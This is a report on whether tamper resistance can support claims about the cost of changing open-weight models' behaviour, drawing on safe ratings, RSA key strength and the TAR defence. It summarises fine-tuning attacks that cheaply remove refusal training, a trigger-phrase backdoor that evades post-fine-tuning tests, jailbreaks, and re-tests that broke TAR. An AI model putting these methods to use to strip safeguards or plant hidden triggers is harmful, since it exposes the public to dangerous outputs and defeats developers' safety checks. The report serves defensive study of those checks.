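# Modification cost as a basis for claims about AI model weights: whether tamper resistance supports them and for how long

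## What a claim about a model's weights says, and how fine-tuning defeats it

Modification cost is the least computing power, data and expertise needed to change how an AI model tends to behave while keeping the model useful. The idea matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A developer who releases such a model may want to assure the public that it will behave safely wherever it runs. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of further training can change that behavior. Some of them now aim for a weaker assurance, that changing it would take at least a stated amount of resources. Security engineers use a similar measure, the work factor, to rate the effort needed to defeat a protection.

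### How a model gets its behavior

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. The weights determine how the model responds to any input. A developer begins with pretraining, in which the network processes a huge amount of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

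Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not consistently help with requests or refuse them. In safety training, the developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and afterwards uses ratings from human evaluators to reward the answers that people prefer. Both steps are fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Customers also fine-tune models, for instance to adapt them to legal drafting or to a language that the original training covered only lightly, and this can change the same weights that safety training changed.

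Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the original model multiplies an input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, the adapted model computes *Wx + BAx*. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but *B* and *A* are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers to train. The "rank" in the name refers to how thin they are. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 and the memory requirement to about a third. People can share the trained addition as a small file, separately from the model, and the technique became a standard tool for ordinary customization.

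### Capabilities and propensities

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity (or disposition) is something it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in these words in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and note that the European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests taking propensities into account. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

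The difference shows up in measurement. More of a capability always helps with a task that needs it. With a propensity, a model can fail by having too little or too much. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this with a product of two S-shaped curves. Leaving out a scaling factor, the chance of success is

σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ)),

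where θ is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the edges of an ideal band, *a* sets how sharp the edges are, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. The product is high only when θ lies inside the band. Refusal fits the pattern, since a model that refuses nothing is dangerous and one that refuses everything is useless. To claim that a model refuses properly is to claim that θ sits in the band and stays there.

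Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also used prompts alone to raise and lower the propensities of six model families. So anyone making a claim about a disposition already needs to state the range of inputs over which it holds, even if the model is never trained further.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that refuses to write malware but would write it competently if it tried therefore has the capability. The usual safety training changes what a model tries to do but leaves most of its competence in place, which is why removing that training matters.

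### Claims about weights and claims about a deployment

People rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, combines several OpenAI models with a chat interface and other software, and such systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. A developer who hosts a model can also watch for abuse, limit or revoke access, and update the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that a user who holds the model can trivially disable the filters.

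A claim about a deployment can rest on the whole system, including its filters, but a weights-level claim covers the model in every setting where the weights run, so it can rest only on what training has put into them. A low rate of harmful answers from a hosted product is poor evidence for a weights-level claim, because filters may be keeping the rate low. Developers of closed models also have some interest in weights-level claims, since their weights could be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

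### The 2023 experiments

An unqualified claim about a model's weights would be that the model refuses harmful requests wherever it runs. In October 2023, three groups published evidence against this claim.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept private while letting customers fine-tune it through an online service. They assembled 330 harmful requests in 11 categories of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4, a stronger model, score each answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst score. They then fine-tuned both models on several kinds of data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of harmless instructions and answers.

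| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples stressing obedience, none harmful in content (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

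The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different standing instruction with each dataset. The first run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the first run on Llama took five training updates. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data stopped none of the attacks.

Fine-tuning can change a model's propensity to answer harmful questions with little effect on its capabilities, so numbers like these need not reflect general damage to the model. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight open-weight models from five organizations, using 100 harmful examples and about one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU). By the paper's count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make its Llama 2 chat models safe. The test included 200 harmful questions from categories absent from the fine-tuning data. The original models gave violating answers to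 between 0% and 25.5% of them, and the altered models to between 98% and 99.5%. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, going from 55.8 to 55.1 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 47.2 to 47.3 for the 7B version. The change in behavior also carried over to questions in Chinese and French, although all the training examples were in English.

Both groups had altered fairly small open-weight models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) altered the largest chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family, which has 70 billion weights. They used low-rank adaptation on one GPU and spent under $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). Scores on two general benchmarks rose by a hundredth of a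 point each. Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights and the dataset.

These figures are prices for removing ordinary safety training. Meta's published account of Llama 2 describes extensive safety work but, as Lermen and colleagues observe, does not discuss hostile fine-tuning. The experiments do not show whether a developer who trained a model to resist tampering from the start could do better.

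The price also fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B, a newer Meta model, in 45 minutes on one GPU for under $2.50. That covers only rented computing, so it is not strictly comparable with the previous year's $200. But the same paper puts the GPU time for such work at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

### The position since

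Developers have since begun to build in some resistance, but the overall judgment has not changed much. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that safeguards on open-weight models remain easier to remove than those on closed ones, that nobody can recall released weights, and that testing how robust a safeguard is remains hard. The same team's earlier *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) called the protective techniques for open-weight models "immature" and reported that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, which is training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge.

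In a more encouraging case mentioned in the 2026 report, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This result concerns what the models can do once their refusals are gone, and it gives no reason to think the refusals would survive fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so defenses can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of the released model does not transfer to the versions that other people make from it.

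### The claim with a price attached

If every safeguard yields to enough effort, a developer can still try to say how much effort. Lermen and colleagues suggested an early version in 2023, as a "less ambitious goal": a guarantee that a model withstands low-rank adaptation up to a certain rank. That version covers a single method. A more general one is a sentence with four blanks:

> As of [date], [modifier] cannot remove [disposition] from this model, and keep it useful, for less than [budget].

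The disposition needs a test and a pass mark, such as a refusal rate on a named set of requests. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns refusal, and honesty or other traits may be easier or harder to change. The modifier is whoever makes the change, with whatever skill and access they have. The budget covers compute, data and expertise. Its unit matters because, as Casper and colleagues note, even thousands of training updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also note that nobody yet knows whether obtaining suitable data is a real obstacle. The claim needs a date because methods improve, as the fall from hours to minutes shows. The words about usefulness are needed because anyone can destroy a model's refusals by scrambling its weights, but they gain nothing by doing so.

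The claim sets a lower bound on what the change costs. A successful attack sets an upper bound, because the change costs no more than the attacker spent. The result of Lermen and colleagues therefore refutes any claim that removing the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B would cost a modifier with their skills more than $200. The true cost may be far lower. A failed attack is even weaker evidence of the cost, because some method that nobody tried might have worked for less.

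### Accidental and deliberate change

Qi and colleagues treat attackers and well-meaning users separately, and anyone filling in the blank for the modifier should do the same. In their example of an accident, a company turns a safe model into a tutor for high school students, trusts the original safety training, and ends up with a chatbot that gives harmful answers. The Alpaca and Dolly rows of the table show this kind of accidental loss of safety. The loss is smaller than what an attacker achieves, but the user is not looking for it.

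A bound on accidents concerns what typical fine-tuning does, so a developer can gather evidence for it by running typical jobs and measuring what remains. Cooperative users will also accept a remedy, such as adding safety examples to their training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. Doubling the safety examples brought no further gain, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5%. A bound on attacks concerns the method that takes the fewest resources, out of all those anyone could find within the budget, and testing typical jobs doesn't reveal that method. The remedy doesn't help against attackers either, because someone who holds the weights will leave the safety examples out.

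A model that resists attackers up to some budget may not be safe with everyone else, because ordinary customers often train on far more data than an attacker needs. Even if a bound of a few hundred dollars holds against every attacker who spends less, a business that spends thousands on harmless fine-tuning could gradually remove the disposition without noticing.

The data also isn't enough to tell whether the person fine-tuning the model is an attacker or someone who weakens its safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues warn that an attacker could search for the harmless datasets that do the most damage. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave mainly when a request contained a secret trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% with the trigger. A safety test after fine-tuning could catch accidental damage like that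 caused by Alpaca and still pass this model.

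## How security engineers state the cost of breaking something

Claims that specify an attacker and a budget are new for AI models, but makers of safes, ciphers and smart cards have used them for decades. They state the cost of an attack in minutes for safes, bits for ciphers and points for smart cards.

### The work factor

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, work factor, is to compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker. It may stop someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second gets through all of them in under half a second.

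Saltzer and Schroeder took the principle from physical security and warned that it fits computers imperfectly. They could calculate the cost of breaking the password because they considered only one attack, guessing. Many protections can't be attacked systematically, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Safeguards trained into a model's weights raise the same difficulty, because engineers can calculate the cost of a known fine-tuning method but not the cost of finding a cheaper one.

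Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) applied the principle to machine learning in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. They wrote that since perfect security is usually impossible, designers should make it as costly as possible to change a system's behavior maliciously "with any attack". Some of that cost comes from the system around the model. In their tests of deployed products, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software, so they suggested cutting off users who send several bad inputs. This doesn't work for a downloaded model, because whoever holds it can make as many attempts as they need in private.

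### Minutes of attack on a safe

Safe makers assume that an attacker can eventually open any safe. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that safes differ in how long an attack takes, what resources it needs and what evidence it leaves. It also says that the safe trade defines its attackers far more precisely than computer security does.

The main American standard for burglary-resistant safes is UL 687, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), which classifies safes by which tools they resist, for how many minutes and on which sides. A TL-30 safe resists tools on its door and front face for 30 minutes. A TRTL-60X6 safe resists tools and cutting torches on all six sides for 60 minutes. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, as the vendor Safe and Vault Store explains, and the testers have the blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand.

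A rating also needs to define a successful attack. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a related test for gun safes, which has three levels. At the second level, two technicians have ten minutes and more aggressive tools than at the first, and they also try to make an opening of six square inches. The third level also lasts ten minutes, but the tools are better and the safe fails if the opening is larger than two square inches.

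One container may need a separate figure for each method of attack. *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a safe or cabinet for the most tightly controlled drugs to withstand 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry, 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 20 man-hours of lock manipulation and 20 man-hours of radiological techniques.

Even a ten-minute delay can help protect a safe, because a burglar has to worry about interruption. Blaze notes that even a container with a government rating of zero minutes against force may take an hour or longer to open in the field, and that opening it may attract considerable attention. A person fine-tuning a model at home is unlikely to be interrupted, so an hour's delay gives almost no protection and the expense has to deter the attacker.

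Blaze regards the ratings from these tests as guidelines for comparing safes, not as strict bounds on the time needed to open one. A better tool or technique could cut that time, so a rating is an approximate lower bound only if nobody invents one. It isn't a very meaningful upper bound either, because a burglar is unlikely to enjoy the favorable conditions of the laboratory.

Attackers sometimes find a way in that a safe's test never covered. Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, relayed a report that two researchers could open safes fitted with a common electronic lock. In one case they used a feature intended for locksmiths and needed no special hardware. How long the steel would have held hardly matters against that attack.

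Older dial locks also have fewer distinct combinations than their dials suggest. A dial with 100 marks and a combination of three numbers nominally gives 1,000,000 combinations. Blaze calculates that, with the loosest dialing tolerance the standard allows, mechanical limits leave about 51,200 that differ in practice. If the owner also follows one manufacturer's advice on choosing a "good" combination, 22,330 remain.

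### Bits of security and retirement dates

Cryptographers measure the strength of a cipher in bits. A strength of *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, roughly the work of trying every key *n* binary digits long, so each additional bit doubles the work. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns these ratings. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, give 112 bits as the current minimum for federal agencies. The measure's full name is "estimated maximum security strength", meaning the most that a cipher can offer given the known attacks.

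RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, shows how the estimate works. Its public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes has broken the key. The best published method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. NIST's guidance for testing cryptographic products turns the running time of the sieve into bits:

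strength ≈ [1.923 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3) − 4.69] / ln 2

The formula gives 80 bits of security for a 1024-bit key, 110 for a 2048-bit key and 132 for a 3072-bit key. NIST lists the two larger sizes at the standard levels of 112 and 128 bits.

NIST also sets dates for retiring keys. Regenscheid (2026) presented its proposed timetable for RSA and other systems that a quantum computer could break. Keys of 112 bits would be deprecated after 2030 and banned after 2035, while keys of 128 bits or more would stay acceptable until the ban. Owners may still use a deprecated key but have to accept some risk. According to an energy-industry document from NAESB that reproduces the timetable, NIST had earlier planned to disallow 112-bit public-key systems from January 2031. The proposed ban comes five years later than that because of the wider move to quantum-resistant systems. The timetable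 was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting.

The dates are based on what NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) calls the algorithm security lifetime, the estimated period in which data under a given cipher and key size stays secure. If the lifetime ends in December 2050, nobody should use the cipher after December 2040 to encrypt data that must stay secret for ten years. New weaknesses or unexpected growth in computing power can end the lifetime early. Encrypting the data again with something stronger then doesn't protect any copy an outsider already has, just as improving a model's safeguards doesn't protect copies of its weights that have already been released.

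### Points for attack potential

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluators look for ways to defeat a product and score each attack on five factors. The points below come from version 3.1 of the scheme's manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
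| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

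Suppose the easiest attack on a smart card takes one expert (6 points) a month (4), with restricted design documents (3), easy access to the card (1) and specialized equipment (4). The total is 18. Scores below 10 count as "basic", 10 to 13 as "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 as "moderate" and 20 to 24 as "high". This attack therefore needs an attacker of moderate potential, so the card withstands attackers only up to the enhanced-basic level.

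An open-weight model scores much lower on the same scale because its design is largely public and access is unlimited. If a rented GPU counts as standard equipment, only time and expertise can add points. The same expert working for the same month would score 10. The score would reach 25, which is past "high", only if the attack took one expert more than six months.

Time in this scheme includes the time needed to discover the attack. That is reasonable for a smart card, because each new attacker still has to obtain a card and work on it. With a model, the first attacker can post the altered weights, and everyone after that only has to download them.

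A certificate covers a particular version of a product for a limited time. Products stay on the international list for five years before moving to an archive, and the European Union's version of the scheme normally limits certificates to five years.

### Why attacks give only upper bounds

Let *C* be the cost of the cheapest method that defeats a protection. A working method that costs $200 proves that *C* ≤ $200. Failed attacks, however many there are, can't prove a lower bound such as *C* ≥ $200, but they do make it more believable. How much more depends on who tried and what they tried.

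*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's experience of attacking its own AI systems. Basic techniques often worked as well as methods that optimize the attack mathematically, and sometimes better. These attacks used the model's inputs, but the lesson also applies to fine-tuning, because a tester who tries only expensive methods can miss the cheaper one that determines *C*. Fixed tests can also miss attacks that work. Evtimov and colleagues note that attackers who knew how a defense worked have consistently broken defenses with high benchmark scores.

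Cryptographers are mostly in the same logical position. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, and a proof that no fast method exists would also settle whether P equals NP. Some researchers are now looking for proofs of this kind about neural networks, but cryptography has mostly done without them.

Confidence in RSA rests on a long record of failed attempts to break it. Capable people have tried in public since it was introduced in 1977, and success would make them famous. RSA's security also depends on the difficulty of factoring, a problem mathematicians studied long before cryptographers used it, so a new weakness would probably mean a discovery about factoring itself.

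If somebody has used RSA carelessly, the computing needed to factor a key is a poor guide to the computing needed to forge a signature. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, described an attack that forges signatures under 1024-bit RSA without factoring the key. It took 1,380 core-years (one processor core running for 1,380 years, or many cores for less time). The attack works only on signatures without padding, which is not how people generally use RSA, and the underlying research dates from 2007.

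Cryptographers also know how the attacker's work grows with key length, at least for the best known method. By the formula above, moving from a 1024-bit to a 2048-bit key multiplies the work of factoring by about a billion, while the owner's slowest operation takes roughly eight times as long. The owner can therefore gain a very large margin with little extra work, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand may do no harm. A developer of open-weight models would need a similar setting that takes little extra work to raise and has a known effect on the work needed to modify the model.

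### The RSA records of September 2026

The company behind RSA published a series of challenge numbers in 1991, and factoring them has become the public measure of how much work an attack takes. Nadia Heninger, who was on the team that set the 829-bit record in 2020, told SciTechDaily that regular records are "necessary to update cryptographic security parameters and key size recommendations". Anyone can check a result by dividing the challenge number by the proposed factor, as Scientific American explains.

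The 2020 record stood for more than six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on September 3, 2026 (PrimePages, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026), and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that both used AI coding agents: Lu used his company's Devin, and Weis used Anthropic's Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the computations ran on idle machines. Scientific American, however, wrote that Lu had seemingly used no AI to factor RSA-260, while mentioning conflicting reports from Devin.

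Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security. NIST's formula gives the same figure, and these for the other sizes:

| RSA key | Strength | Work compared with the 2020 record |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits (2020 record) | 72 | 1 |
| 862 bits (September 3, 2026) | 74 | 2.6 times |
| 896 bits (September 19, 2026) | 75 | 6.7 times |
| 1024 bits | 80 | 200 times |
| 2048 bits | 110 | 230 billion times |

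Neither record contradicts the formula. An increase to less than seven times the work of 2020 is not surprising after six years of cheaper and faster chips. The more interesting change is that coding agents now do much of the work of rewriting specialized mathematical software for a different kind of processor, which used to take skilled people a good deal of time. An estimate that counted only computing steps would have missed this change. Coding agents may also undermine any claim about model weights that relies on attackers lacking skill.

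Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of GPUs in data centers. This did little to undermine NIST's schedule for retiring keys, because NIST had stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, more than twelve years before the attack became feasible. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model in this way, so any safety margin has to exist at release.

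### Questions for a claim about model weights

Experience with safes and ciphers suggests what to ask about each blank in a claim about modification cost, and about the testing behind it.

- Which attacker does the claim cover? Anyone who downloads a model has the equivalent of the safe's blueprints, so a test in which the attackers don't know how the defense works covers only the careless ones.
- What is the budget, and does it include the work of finding the method and collecting the data?
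- What counts as success? A model has no equivalent of a six-square-inch hole, so the answer depends on the tests that the developer chooses.
- Who did the testing? Developers know their own defense best but have little to gain from breaking it, and outsiders who would like to publish a break may try harder and try different things.
- When does the claim expire? Somebody has to choose the date before the attack arrives, and allow for the years in which people will go on using copies of the model.

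## TAR: training a model against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training does not prepare a model to resist later fine-tuning. Some researchers have tried to add this resistance by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights so that the attack works badly. In August 2024, a group led by Rishub Tamirisa published one prominent method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), and reported that its safeguards survived thousands of training updates. About four months later, another group reported removing one of those safeguards with 1,000 updates.

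### Self-destructing models

The idea is older than the 2023 experiments on chat models. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed models that work normally on the tasks their developers want but are so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an adversary would rather train a new model from scratch. Despite the name, these models do not delete anything.

Henderson and colleagues wanted to increase the compute, data and talent that an attacker needs. Adapting a model takes more compute if it learns the harmful task slowly, and more data if it learns little from each example. They argued that developers should plan for attackers who hold the weights, since Meta's first Llama model had leaked online despite restrictions on access.

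Their target also implies a limit on what any such defense can achieve, because an attacker has no reason to spend more on altering a model than it would cost to train an equivalent one or find an unprotected model of the same quality.

Henderson and colleagues used meta-learning, which means training a model to respond in a particular way to further training. Researchers usually use it to help a model learn new tasks quickly, but here the aim was to make the model learn one chosen task slowly. They tested the method on a small BERT-style language model, an older design used mostly for classifying text. The trained model could still classify people's professions, but attempts to adapt it to identify their gender largely failed. A simpler method, which penalized the model for doing well at the harmful task without simulating further training, did little to make the model harder to adapt.

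### Conditions for immunization

Two years later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a successful defense would have to achieve. Let *f*(*t*) be the harmfulness of a model after *t* training updates on harmful data, and let φ be the highest level that the defender accepts. They defined two grades of resistance:

- Strong resistance: *f*(*t*) ≤ φ for every *t*, however long the attacker trains.
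- Weak resistance: *f*(*t*) ≤ φ until the attacker has made more updates than the budget allows.

Weak resistance is a claim about modification cost, measured in training updates. Rosati and colleagues added three conditions. Stability means the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization means the defense also works against harmful data that the defender never saw. Trainability means honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. They made trainability optional, but warned that without it, people with no bad intentions would have a reason to undo the defense.

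They also advised researchers to test a defense with as much data as possible and a wide range of settings, to design attacks that exploit knowledge of the defense, and to disclose when it fails. Ideally, researchers would also guarantee mathematically how many examples an attacker needs. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model on example answers. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), published in November, continues the work on immunization and still assumes an attacker who chooses the training settings and has a limited budget.

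### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the meta-learning approach to modern chat models. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can run roughly 1,000 to 5,000 updates, but can't use a significant fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. They applied TAR mainly to a capability, using it with unlearning to keep a model from recovering knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They also tried it on refusal, which is a propensity.

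The method has four steps:

1. The researchers install an initial safeguard. For unlearning, they train the model until text on the forbidden subject produces random noise inside the network, while other text has its normal effect.
2. In the inner loop, they simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 updates, usually on text about the forbidden subject. For biosecurity they used six versions of the attack, with different data and different sizes of update.
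3. At several points along the simulated attack, they measure how well the safeguard has held. The result is the tamper-resistance loss, a number that is low when the safeguard holds.
4. In the outer loop, they discard the attacked weights, go back to the weights from before the attack, and adjust those so that the loss after an attack will be lower next time. The same adjustment takes account of a second number, the retain loss, which goes up if the model gets worse at harmless text.

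For unlearning, they repeated steps 2 to 4 for 750 rounds. As a formula, they looked for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[*L*_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the different attacks. *L*_TR and *L*_retain are the two losses, and the two λ values set how much each one counts. The retain loss is itself an average over harmless texts *x*:

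*L*_retain(θ) = E[*L*_LM(θ, *x*) + ‖*h*_θ(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²].

The first part measures how badly the model predicts the text. The second measures how far the network's internal activity *h* has moved from what it was after step 1.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects the result of 64 further updates would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead calculated the correction that would help at the attacked weights and applied it to the original weights, as if the attack had moved each weight by a fixed amount.

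Tamirisa and colleagues also changed what the tamper-resistance loss measures. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, or prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a chat model, it learned to make the error rise sharply during the attacker's first few updates, but the attacker then quickly recovered. So for unlearning they maximized entropy instead, which is highest when the model gives every possible next word the same probability. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

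### The reported results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 8 billion weights. They measured forbidden knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. In the August 2024 version of their paper, they tested 28 attacks and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 updates. They later corrected an error and reran the tests with 500 updates by default. The table gives averages from the rerun, over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects.

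| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP score, no defense | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best other method, after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, no defense | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR held up far better than the other methods on average, mostly because it trains against simulated attacks. Without that training, when the model had only the initial safeguard, attacks raised its biosecurity score from 27.3% to 61.6%. The TAR model also remained trainable to some extent, since harmless fine-tuning raised its economics score by 5 points and its biosecurity score by only 2.

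The defense lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. The weight λ_TR controls the trade-off between general knowledge and resistance. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered the biosecurity score after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%. The length of the simulated attack also affects resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised it in stages from 8 updates to 64, the safeguard lasted longer each time. These two settings are the closest thing TAR has to a cipher's key length, but increasing resistance makes the model considerably less useful or takes considerably more computing, and no formula gives how much extra work this creates for the attacker.

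The results for refusal, which are more relevant to claims about a disposition, were much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 541 harmful conversations and then requested harmful answers using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The jailbreaks worked 72.5% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% of the time on the TAR version, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Before any fine-tuning, they had worked more than twice as often on the TAR version (31.4%) as on the ordinary one (14.7%).

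In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, low-rank adaptation, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the weights, also largely broke the unlearning safeguard. An earlier version of TAR had failed against a two-stage attack that combined harmless and forbidden text. After they added a short version of that attack to the simulations, the score after the full-length attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They saw this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also suggests that TAR's protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer anticipated before release.

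### The re-test

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers test such defenses. A group from Princeton and Google posted the first version in December 2024. Xiangyu Qi had led one of the 2023 experiments on fine-tuning, and co-author Peter Henderson had proposed self-destructing models. The group repeated the defenders' own attacks, with small changes, on the protected models the defenders had released. For TAR, they tested the biosecurity version and made four kinds of change to the attacks.

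Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biosecurity score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five exceeded 60% for all three attacks, not far below the undefended model's score of about 70%. Many other runs failed, as the original ones had, but an attacker can keep the best of five, so the failures only multiply the compute needed by a small number.

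The TAR group wrote its own fine-tuning program. When Qi and colleagues switched to a standard, widely used one, the attacks generally became more reliable.

Changing the schedule that sets the size of the updates over the run made the attack succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues made this change after examining why some of the original attacks had failed. The training error had risen sharply during the first few updates, and they suspected that the resulting large changes to the weights were wrecking the model. A schedule that limited the early updates avoided most of this. The weakness looks a lot like the one that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in the older loss and tried to remove.

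Fine-tuning only on harmless biology text, which covers knowledge TAR was meant to preserve, also restored most of the hazardous knowledge it was meant to remove. The text should not have taught the model this, so Qi and colleagues concluded that the hazardous knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

Of these changes, only the attack with harmless text made a single run need much more computing, about three times as much. An attacker did not need to fine-tune the first model that the TAR group released. That model scored around 25% in the usual test, which reads off the model's preferred letter, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its normal chat format and read the full answers. The TAR group released a second version in October 2024 that no longer had this weakness, and the results above are for that version.

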